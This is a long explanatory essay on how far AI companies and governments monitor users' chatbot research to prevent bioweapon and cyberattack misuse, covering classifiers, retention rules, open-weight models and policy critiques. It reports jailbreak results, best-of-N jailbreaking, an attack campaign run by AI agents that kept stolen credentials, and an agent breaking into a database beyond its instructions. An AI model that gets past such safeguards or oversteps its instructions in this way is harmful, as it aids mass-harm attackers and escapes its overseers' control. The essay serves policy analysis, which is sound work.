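# How far to monitor individuals' research to prevent catastrophic misuse

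## What is monitored, who monitors it, and what harm is feared

Monitoring research to prevent catastrophic misuse means watching what people ask, read, study or buy to find the few who intend mass harm before they act. Governments have done some of this for decades, through police work and controls on dangerous materials. AI companies now do a growing share, because many people put their questions to a few chatbots and the companies can see the text. People disagree about how far monitoring should go, because records that might expose a weapons plot also contain questions from students, patients and scientists.

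Someone who asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how a dangerous virus spreads from person to person may be a nursing student, a novelist or a vaccine researcher. Very rarely, it may be someone planning an attack, who could use exactly the same words. A person or a piece of software has to decide whether to answer, whether to keep a record, whether an employee should read it and whether to tell the police.

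### Controls on the answer

The first of those decisions belongs to model-level controls, the safeguards that act on what an AI system will say or do. Refusal training is the most familiar. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, explains in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that developers tune a model on examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals to help with weapons. They then ask people which of several answers they prefer and reward the model for giving answers like those.

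A classifier is an automated system, separate from the model, that sorts text into categories, here dangerous or not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's strongest models, describes a two-tier system that runs on every conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model reads the exchange, classifies the answer by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high. The Forum classes refusal training as "model-level" and classifiers as "system-level", because a classifier does not change the model's parameters. The two are alike for privacy, since both act on the answer and neither requires the user's identity.

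For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI sorted biology requests into three grades. The model refused all help with weaponization. It withheld detailed instructions for high-risk "dual-use" work (work useful for both vaccines and weapons), such as modifying a pathogen. It still gave general scientific explanations, which would normally include answering the question about how a virus spreads.

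The filters miss some dangerous exchanges and flag some harmless ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that, on test cases OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the slower model caught about 84% of the dangerous exchanges, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms so that the model would miss fewer dangerous exchanges. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with its own set of requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused and let through 95.3% of the harmless ones.

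### The five steps of watching a user

User-level monitoring means collecting, keeping or examining what identified people or accounts do, in order to find and stop dangerous ones. It therefore burdens people differently from blocking, which deprives them of an answer. The five steps are to collect, retain, flag, review and act. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles the later steps.

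A chatbot company has to receive a question to answer it, so collecting users' text takes little extra effort. How reliably the company can link that text to a person varies. Many other firms build OpenAI's models into their own products and can send a "safety identifier" with each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole product. Some requests arrive with no lasting identifier, and OpenAI's systems cannot link these into a history.

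Retention means keeping prompts and answers for a set time after the system has processed them. OpenAI's April statement gives no period, but its reviewers look at patterns of behaviour over time, so some data must be kept. The strictest limit is zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the provider keeps none of a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Scanning can continue without storage. OpenAI honours ZDR agreements while running a separate monitor for misconduct by the AI model itself, but as a result it cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation.

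OpenAI flags suspicious activity by applying classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material) to what users write and how they behave. How much gets flagged depends on the subjects chosen and the level of suspicion required. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set the first filter to catch at least 95% of all biology-related content, innocent or not, and left the second tier to separate the innocent from the suspicious.

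OpenAI's trained reviewers may read a flagged conversation, along with its context and any relevant pattern over time, under confidentiality rules and with limited access. They can dismiss the flag, find a policy violation, or escalate the case. In biology and cybersecurity, an account that crosses a risk threshold may first go through a deeper automated review, and only certain cases then go to a human.

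At the last step, OpenAI may watch an account more closely, suggest that its owner apply for verified access (sensitive help reserved for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked), restrict what the account can do, or ban it and look for the same person's other accounts. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a smaller set of cases in depth, and if the conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk to others, it refers the user to the police. Its criteria for referral are deliberately flexible, because a user may never state a target, a means and a date. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada led the company to change how it handles referrals.

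A company can expand any one of these steps without changing the others. It could scan every message and store none of them, store everything for a year but let nobody open a file without a court order, or keep its filters as they are and call the police sooner. A request for "more monitoring" is therefore vague unless it names the step, and the loss of privacy differs a great deal from one step to the next.

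Controlling the model and monitoring its users also overlap. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that a blocked answer also triggers automated review and, when needed, human review. Monitoring can in turn change what the model will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk, so two people who ask the same question about a virus may get different answers because of what each typed before.

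### Who watches, and whom

In the cases so far, companies act on their own initiative. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that American law generally restricts companies from reading users' communications, with exceptions such as when the user has consented or the provider is protecting its own service. AI companies can report urgent threats to the authorities, but no clear law requires them to.

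Legal duties to report vary in how much they require. American online services must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they have no duty to look for it. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires more of banks, which must keep records of their customers and transactions and report transactions above certain sizes, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. De Mello Barreto treats both as possible patterns for AI. Applied to AI, the bank rules would reach much further into ordinary life, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank.

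The state can also monitor people directly or compel a company to hand over its records, and constitutional limits on searches then apply. State and company monitoring also differ in practice. A company can close a user's account, but the user can open one with a competitor the same day. The police can go to a suspect's home, though they may have the wrong person.

It also matters whether monitoring starts from a suspect. A detective traditionally identifies a suspect first and then asks for that person's documents. OpenAI instead runs classifiers on all users to identify suspects, and then monitors those suspects more closely. For accounts it already rates as high risk, it lets its cybersecurity monitors use more context.

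Monitoring can also cover users' identities and the physical materials they buy. The Frontier Model Forum lists the drawbacks of identity checks: friction, stolen identities, and the loss of people with honest reasons to stay anonymous. Checks on materials come later, when someone tries to make something with what they have learned. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and verify the buyer, without learning what the buyer has been reading. When the Forum wrote in July 2025, no law required this screening and some companies did not do it.

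Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a warning from RAND, an American policy research organisation, that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. RAND's layers of safeguards are restricted access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Only detection of misuse requires anyone to examine what users say.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

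Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage. De Mello Barreto identifies two kinds that AI could make easier, creating deadly pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure, and distinguishes them from crimes such as fraud and copyright infringement. Examples of comparable damage in OpenAI's scenarios for GPT-6 Astra are self-spreading attack code aimed at a widely used system, sabotage of industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions.

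A mass shooting falls outside this definition and also leaves different evidence. A shooter needs little technical help, so if anything reveals the plan, it is talk of intent, perhaps in a few angry conversations. According to OpenAI's analysis for ChatGPT agent, someone building a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. Each question might look like ordinary laboratory work, which is what most people with a long history of such questions are doing. A reviewer who is good at spotting potential shooters may therefore miss someone building a biological weapon.

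Fraud also happens constantly and its victims complain, so investigators can learn from many past cases and recover some of the money. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to learn the warning signs, and the victims of an epidemic could not be compensated in the same way.

Yet companies tend to run all of this through one system. OpenAI's usage policies list threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and "illicit activity" together, and the April 2026 pipeline covers them all. This is convenient, and probably sensible for a single safety team, but it means that rules meant for one kind of harm get applied to others. A person might accept the scanning of every conversation because millions of lives could be at stake, but not to catch petty drug dealers. Similarly, "imminent and credible" is a reasonable test for a threat of violence but an odd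 one for a weapons project that is still months from producing anything. De Mello Barreto suggests that a monitoring law could bar the police from using the collected data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they come across other offences.

### What developers say their models can do

Monitoring is urgent only if chatbots can help someone make a weapon, and until 2025 developers mostly said that they added little. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 then reported that the company could not rule out dangerous help with such weapons, and Anthropic released the model under stronger safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, its term for models that could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though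 it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The 2026 statements are firmer. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged the company to commission independent risk assessments and run more tests with human participants. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a rating of High in September and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the newer model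 highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond its predecessors.

These ratings rest largely on written tests, and a high score does not show that someone could make a working weapon. OpenAI ran a more direct experiment with ChatGPT agent in 2025. It gave contractors trained in sciences other than biology two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary internet access and one with the AI as well. With the AI, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. The study could detect only a large effect, and newer models have long since surpassed the one it tested, so it does not show whether the systems of late 2026 are dangerous or safe.

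There are now real cases as well as tests. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) counted five cases and noted that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails. The people it blocked were trained scientists, whereas OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices. The phrase "could support" describes their work and leaves open whether any of them wanted a weapon.

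## Why weak controls on AI models lead to monitoring of users

If a model can help someone build a weapon and its safeguards sometimes fail, monitoring its users looks like the natural next defence. The substitution argument is a stricter version of this idea, in which monitoring of users must replace controls on the model where those controls fail. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Capable AI models can give real help towards mass harm.
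2. Controls on the models let some of that help through.
3. No other checkpoint would stop a dangerous user in time.
4. Monitoring users would stop them.
5. So companies or governments should monitor users.

Several policy proposals rely on this reasoning without stating it. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that governments lack AI companies' data on suspicious users, while the companies lack classified intelligence, and that the two should share what they have. According to *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, a report by the Greek news site Newsit, members of both parties in the US Congress have introduced bills that would require AI companies to report signs that a user is seeking information about weapons of mass destruction.

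The conclusion could be wrong even if all four premises are true, because none of them covers the burden monitoring places on people who mean no harm, or whether a company could fix the model instead.

### Whether chatbots give real help

Sceptics think chatbots mostly repeat what libraries already hold. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too. The historical record is also fairly reassuring. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, counts only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, and those were fairly small.

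People usually distinguish AI models from books by pointing out that a book cannot answer questions. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told NBC News that lack of access to top experts used to be a major obstacle for groups that wanted biological weapons, and that leading models now give far more people access to that expertise (*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, 2025). He conceded that carrying out an attack remains a major challenge.

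A study that Anthropic commissioned in 2025 partly supports both sides. Groups of eight to ten people with no relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. One group could use the internet and another could use Claude Opus 4, then a new model. Neither produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, though the group with Claude did better.

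Writing a better plan is still far from succeeding in a laboratory. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons that NBC News had obtained from an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download and run. Many individual steps looked correct to Batalis, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

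All of this evidence concerns models from 2025, and developers have since rated their newer ones as more dangerous. It seems fair to accept that the strongest models of late 2026 give attackers some real help, but also to doubt that lacking such help is usually what stops them from causing a catastrophe. How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, thinks a lone attacker with some college biology could get help with small, targeted attacks. For a terrorist organisation with money and staff, he expects something closer to a university adviser who can explain why an experiment failed. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports both estimates. If Chaudhry is right, the users who matter most for catastrophic misuse are organised and careful, and probably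 the least likely to type their plans into an account under their own names.

### How much the controls let through

That investigation, which the Journal published on 25 July 2026, is the most direct evidence that controls on models let dangerous answers through. After OpenAI improved ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it how to make biological weapons and poisons, and it gave some of them usable answers. OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow the instructions. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

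OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also restated its "imminent and credible" rule for referrals. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a spokesperson added that the company's safeguards had become "significantly stronger".

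The investigation does not establish what the users intended. People familiar with similar questions put to Claude, Gemini and Grok, the chatbots of Anthropic, Google and xAI, could not say whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Pearl also notes that the Journal did not fully explain how anyone detected the queries. So there is good evidence that users received dangerous answers, but only weak evidence about whether any of those users were dangerous.

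Safeguards failed more often in some developers' models than in others when NBC News tested them in 2025. Its reporters tried one method of bypassing the safeguards on several OpenAI models. GPT-5, the company's flagship at the time, refused in all 20 attempts. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that ChatGPT sometimes used in its place, complied 49% of the time, and the older o4-mini complied 93% of the time. Two open-weight OpenAI models complied in 243 of 250 attempts. The latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama all refused when the reporters tried the same method.

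A model that resists one trick is not necessarily safe. Grok refused NBC's requests, but the British broadcaster LBC later found that it could get weapons instructions from Grok, according to the business magazine Inc. Still, NBC's results count against treating leakage as a fixed property of AI, because two models that the same company was selling at the same time gave very different results.

Harmful answers also get through partly because of business decisions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. This weakens the argument that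 leaky controls make it necessary to monitor users. When a company chooses a looser filter and then monitors everyone to make up for it, its customers lose some of their privacy because of that choice.

Companies could instead tighten the filter. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the industry to block a much wider range of biology, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. He argues that companies cannot fix dangers no expert has warned them about, which is a reason to block whole areas rather than questions known to be dangerous.

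Tighter filters can also block legitimate users. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes what happened when attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked leading closed models to help with the defence, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests, so the staff turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without those restrictions. Filters struggle with such cases because a student and a terrorist can ask the same question in the same words. Information about the asker might tell them apart, which is the best reason for moving from controls on the answer to some scrutiny of the user.

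### Whether another checkpoint would stop the user

A person with good instructions still has to obtain materials, learn to handle them and avoid the police, and somebody other than the chatbot company might notice at any of these steps. RedMonk's analysis reports the view that the practical barriers to making biological or nuclear weapons are far higher than those to attacking software.

Ordinary police work sometimes catches people who are planning attacks. According to Inc., the Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 who was planning to attack crowded parts of major cities with a toxin, and recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. They seem to have found him before they read his questions, so the chat records helped to make a case rather than to prevent an attack. One arrest is weak evidence of how many plotters the police miss.

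Other checkpoints are weak because they are unfinished. AI industry leaders have signed a letter urging Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. As long as screening stays voluntary, it is partly true that no other checkpoint would stop a user in time, but this supports a screening law at least as much as it supports monitoring chats.

DNA screening would do nothing about nerve agents or explosives. Hersman and Nelson criticise AI safety work for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglecting chemical weapons, improvised explosives, and attacks by states or organised groups, each of which involves different technical steps. They also worry that someone exploring a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. The case for monitoring users' behaviour is somewhat stronger for chemical weapons and explosives.

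The case for monitoring users is even stronger for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need a pathogen or a laboratory. The only remaining checks are defenders patching their software and watching their networks. However, unmonitored models are already useful for software work, which weakens the case.

### What monitoring adds to a refusal

A monitor that detects a dangerous exchange as it happens could block the answer. Watching the user therefore helps only when no single exchange reveals the danger, or when the company detects it too late to block the answer.

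Repeated attempts are the clearest example. SecureBio's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra was 82.9%. If each new attempt had the same independent 17.1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.829¹⁰, or about 85%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model will refuse some requests however often a user repeats them, and one answer is not enough to make a weapon. But a filter that treats each attempt separately lets a determined person keep trying, while a company that links the attempts to one account can cut that person off after the third or fourth. To do so, the company has to keep some record of the attempts, which reduces users' privacy.

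Monitoring can also catch a user too late to keep dangerous information from them. The users in the Journal's investigation already had their answers when OpenAI suspended them. In one case that Antena 3 relays, a user obtained detailed instructions for making a poison and then said they intended to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended the account and told nobody.

With two intended victims, the case was not a catastrophe, but it is hard to imagine a plainer warning. The company had already collected the message and connected it to an account, so collecting more data or keeping it longer would have added nothing. The referral to the police seems to have failed. People who cite the Journal's findings as a reason for wider monitoring are often describing failures of this kind, which wider monitoring does not fix.

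In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raises a further objection. Technology companies now carry almost everything people write, including text messages, emails and documents in cloud storage, so a duty to report suspicious chats would presumably spread to all of it. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says he sees no significant difference between monitoring chatbot conversations and having Google monitor emails.

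The substitution argument depends on the fact that a chatbot writes its replies, whereas an email service only carries messages between people. A company whose product writes harmful instructions is more responsible for them than an email service is for delivering them. This responsibility gives the company a reason to watch for requests that its model might wrongly answer, but no reason to read the diary entries, medical worries or political opinions that users also type into the chat.

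### Models that no provider can watch

OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT because users' questions all go to its servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no data, so it can't flag conversations, suspend accounts or report users. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can alter it and often remove some of its safeguards. A developer that loses control over its model therefore tends to lose the ability to monitor users as well.

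How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which only their developers can run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day for every day without a new release. Labs may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the most capable models could be longer.

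Other ways of measuring the lag give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of about four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, May 2026) found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, which suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch AI put the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in the autumn. Tom's Hardware thinks that tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models could lengthen the general lag to nine months.

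Even if the lag is ten months, the longest of these figures, today's best open-weight models would match the closed models of early 2026 and be well past ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as a "High" biological risk in July 2025. General scores do not measure skill in biology, but monitoring ChatGPT probably no longer stops anyone from getting whatever help ChatGPT agent could give.

The size of the largest open-weight models limits the problem for now. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, describes such models as open but not runnable by most who hold them. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below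 the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore rent access from a hosting company, which receives their questions and could monitor them. A well-funded group can buy or rent the machines to run the models itself and avoid the host as well.

Smaller budgets are already enough to develop some software attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. An attacker could do the same without any developer monitoring how the model is used.

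People do not always choose the tool least likely to expose them, however. Hundreds of users took their questions to ChatGPT, and the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were using Claude, though they could presumably have looked elsewhere. Closed models were better and easier to use. Provider monitoring can catch people who are impatient, careless or unaware of it, some of whom may be dangerous. But it does not make up for weak controls, because the person who most wants to avoid monitoring can use an unmonitored model instead.

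### The charge that companies regulate users instead of products

Some critics think the argument is popular for reasons that have little to do with its premises. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, made this case in The Conversation in March 2026. He was responding to promises OpenAI made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which included reporting threats directly to Canada's national police. The company had banned the shooter months earlier without telling the police. *OpenAI's safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) calls this a "surveillance substitution", in which companies' surveillance of AI users fills the gap left by a lack of democratic regulation of AI.

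Bélisle-Pipon objects that such a settlement imposes no duties on how a company designs or tests a model, or on how the model responds to someone who keeps describing violence. A private company decides which users are dangerous, under rules it writes itself, before the police become involved. Bélisle-Pipon does not accuse OpenAI of bad faith, and thinks it is doing what any firm would do to prevent binding laws.

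Companies' incentives fit this account. Monitoring is cheap for a company that already receives the text, and most users never notice it. Refusals annoy customers, and legal requirements for the model itself would bring costs and lawsuits. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If American courts agree, legislators will find it harder to regulate what chatbots say, and monitoring what users say will look more attractive.

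Governments have taken some action on the product itself, though. In 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the use abroad of two Anthropic models. Anthropic suspended all access to them, and the department lifted the restrictions after the company said it had removed the ways around their safeguards. Antena 3 mentions the episode only in passing, but it is close to a direct test of the critique, because the developer answered the government's objection with a repair that did not depend on reading anyone's chats.

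CybersecAsia describes two similar bills before Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Both put the burden on developers. The charge that monitoring users is a substitute for controlling models therefore fits Canada's first response to Tumbler Ridge better than American policy as a whole, which is moving toward both.

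A company's motive doesn't settle whether its monitoring is justified, since OpenAI could prefer surveillance because it is cheap and that surveillance could still prevent an attack. Bélisle-Pipon would keep referrals, but wants Parliament to set the thresholds, an independent body to assess flagged conversations, and regulators to examine the models as well. These changes would keep much of the user monitoring but take control of it away from the company.

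### Versions of the conclusion that hold up

Leaky safeguards are too weak a reason for companies to monitor everyone's questions. The argument for doing so also tends to expand. Once users can switch to open-weight models, the same reasoning supports monitoring the companies that host those models, then the firms that rent out the chips, and eventually the books and search engines that provide the same information. A person can accept each step and still reach a conclusion they would have rejected at the start.

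The premises support combining company data with state intelligence only by sharing the records of accounts that have already shown signs of seeking a weapon. Nothing about other users suggests that the model's controls have failed, so the premises give no reason to open their records.

A narrower duty on frontier companies is better. A developer whose closed model gives more help with weapons than any unmonitored model has good reason to link an account's repeated attempts to get such help in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and to have trained people review the worst of them. It should also have to show that it could not reasonably have blocked the answers instead. The reason for monitoring weakens as open-weight models catch up, so the developer should remove subjects from its watch list as well as add them. Based on Raschka's figures, it might review the list about every three months.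 Companies will be reluctant to remove subjects, because nobody will blame them for monitoring too much until it harms an innocent person.

A company hardly needs the substitution argument to justify reporting an explicit threat to the police. When a user asks for a poison and names the intended victims, the company already has all the information it needs to act.

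## Keeping records of AI use to find patterns of misuse

Linking one user's repeated attempts at misuse requires a record of them, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their largest customers argued over how much a company should keep and who should hold it. The customers got most of what they wanted, but nothing changed for people with ordinary personal accounts.

### Why a single request can look harmless

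A filter that judges each request separately misses danger that comes from a combination of requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff routinely ask both questions, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

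Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives more cases. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns spread their work over many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Stolen credentials are especially awkward because the thief's requests arrive under an honest customer's name.

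Detecting these attacks takes different kinds of records. To stop best-of-N jailbreaking, a company mostly needs a count of how often its filter has blocked an account. Anthropic kept something close to that even under older ZDR agreements, when it retained the results of its safety classifiers but normally not the text. Houze's example is harder because neither question would have set off a classifier, so software has to check what the person wrote, or at least a summary of it. The main reason to keep text is therefore to catch attacks in which every step passes the filter.

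Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its partial retreat

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that every prompt and answer on its most capable models be kept for 30 days. The models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The rule changed nothing for people on personal plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements could keep those agreements for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones.

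Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did so. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic argued detection requires storing data for a meaningful period but did not argue that 30 days is the right one. Thirty days suits a hacking campaign better than a biological weapons project, which could involve months of questions. The stored records might cover only some of those questions, unless an early one was flagged and Anthropic kept the material longer.

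Customers immediately objected to the retention requirement. Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not use the models, because trusting another company with their data meant notifying their own clients and reworking contracts. Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir pressed for zero data retention guarantees that Anthropic could not revoke, and that Nvidia moved its proprietary projects to its own Nemotron models. Retention can therefore weaken safety monitoring, because Anthropic cannot see work done on Nemotron.

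Some security specialists thought the complaints were overblown. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already log email and database activity, and that anyone whose data is too sensitive to be logged could run an open-weight model on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs doubted that a developer could build adequate safeguards without logs, and expected 30-day retention to spread to all new models.

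In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests. A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) and said that eligible customers could keep ZDR on its frontier models. The Wall Street Journal read this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

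On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored records to the customer. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic kept its real-time filters and enforcement in place, and in *Covered Models* it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

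The temporary arrangement weakens the claim that these records are "essential". For weeks or months, Anthropic kept no 30-day record of large companies' use of models it considered dangerous enough to need one. It probably judged that known banks and manufacturers posed little risk, which is reasonable but means the original rule was too broad. It probably also feared losing them to OpenAI.

The retreat is only partial. Thirty-day retention remains the default for business customers without a special arrangement, and Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November.

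### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

A company that wants EFS first sets up storage in its own cloud account, currently with Amazon or Google. The company holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit logs. When an employee or a program sends Claude a request, the model answers as usual and the real-time filters run. The system then transfers the text to the company's storage and promptly deletes the temporary copies.

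The customer company still has to keep the records for 30 days, but in its own account. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the encrypted records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, and the customer's staff cannot read them directly. This presumably makes it harder for an insider to study or edit them.

Software then looks for patterns across the stored requests in occasional 15-minute scans, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the checks and the data never leaves its environment. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities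 and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

If the software flags any transcripts, it creates a "Safety Case" containing the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identifying numbers, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case from storage or through a programming interface. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related text. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes how the security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The team cannot open the sealed records directly, so it presumably matches the numbers against its own logs.

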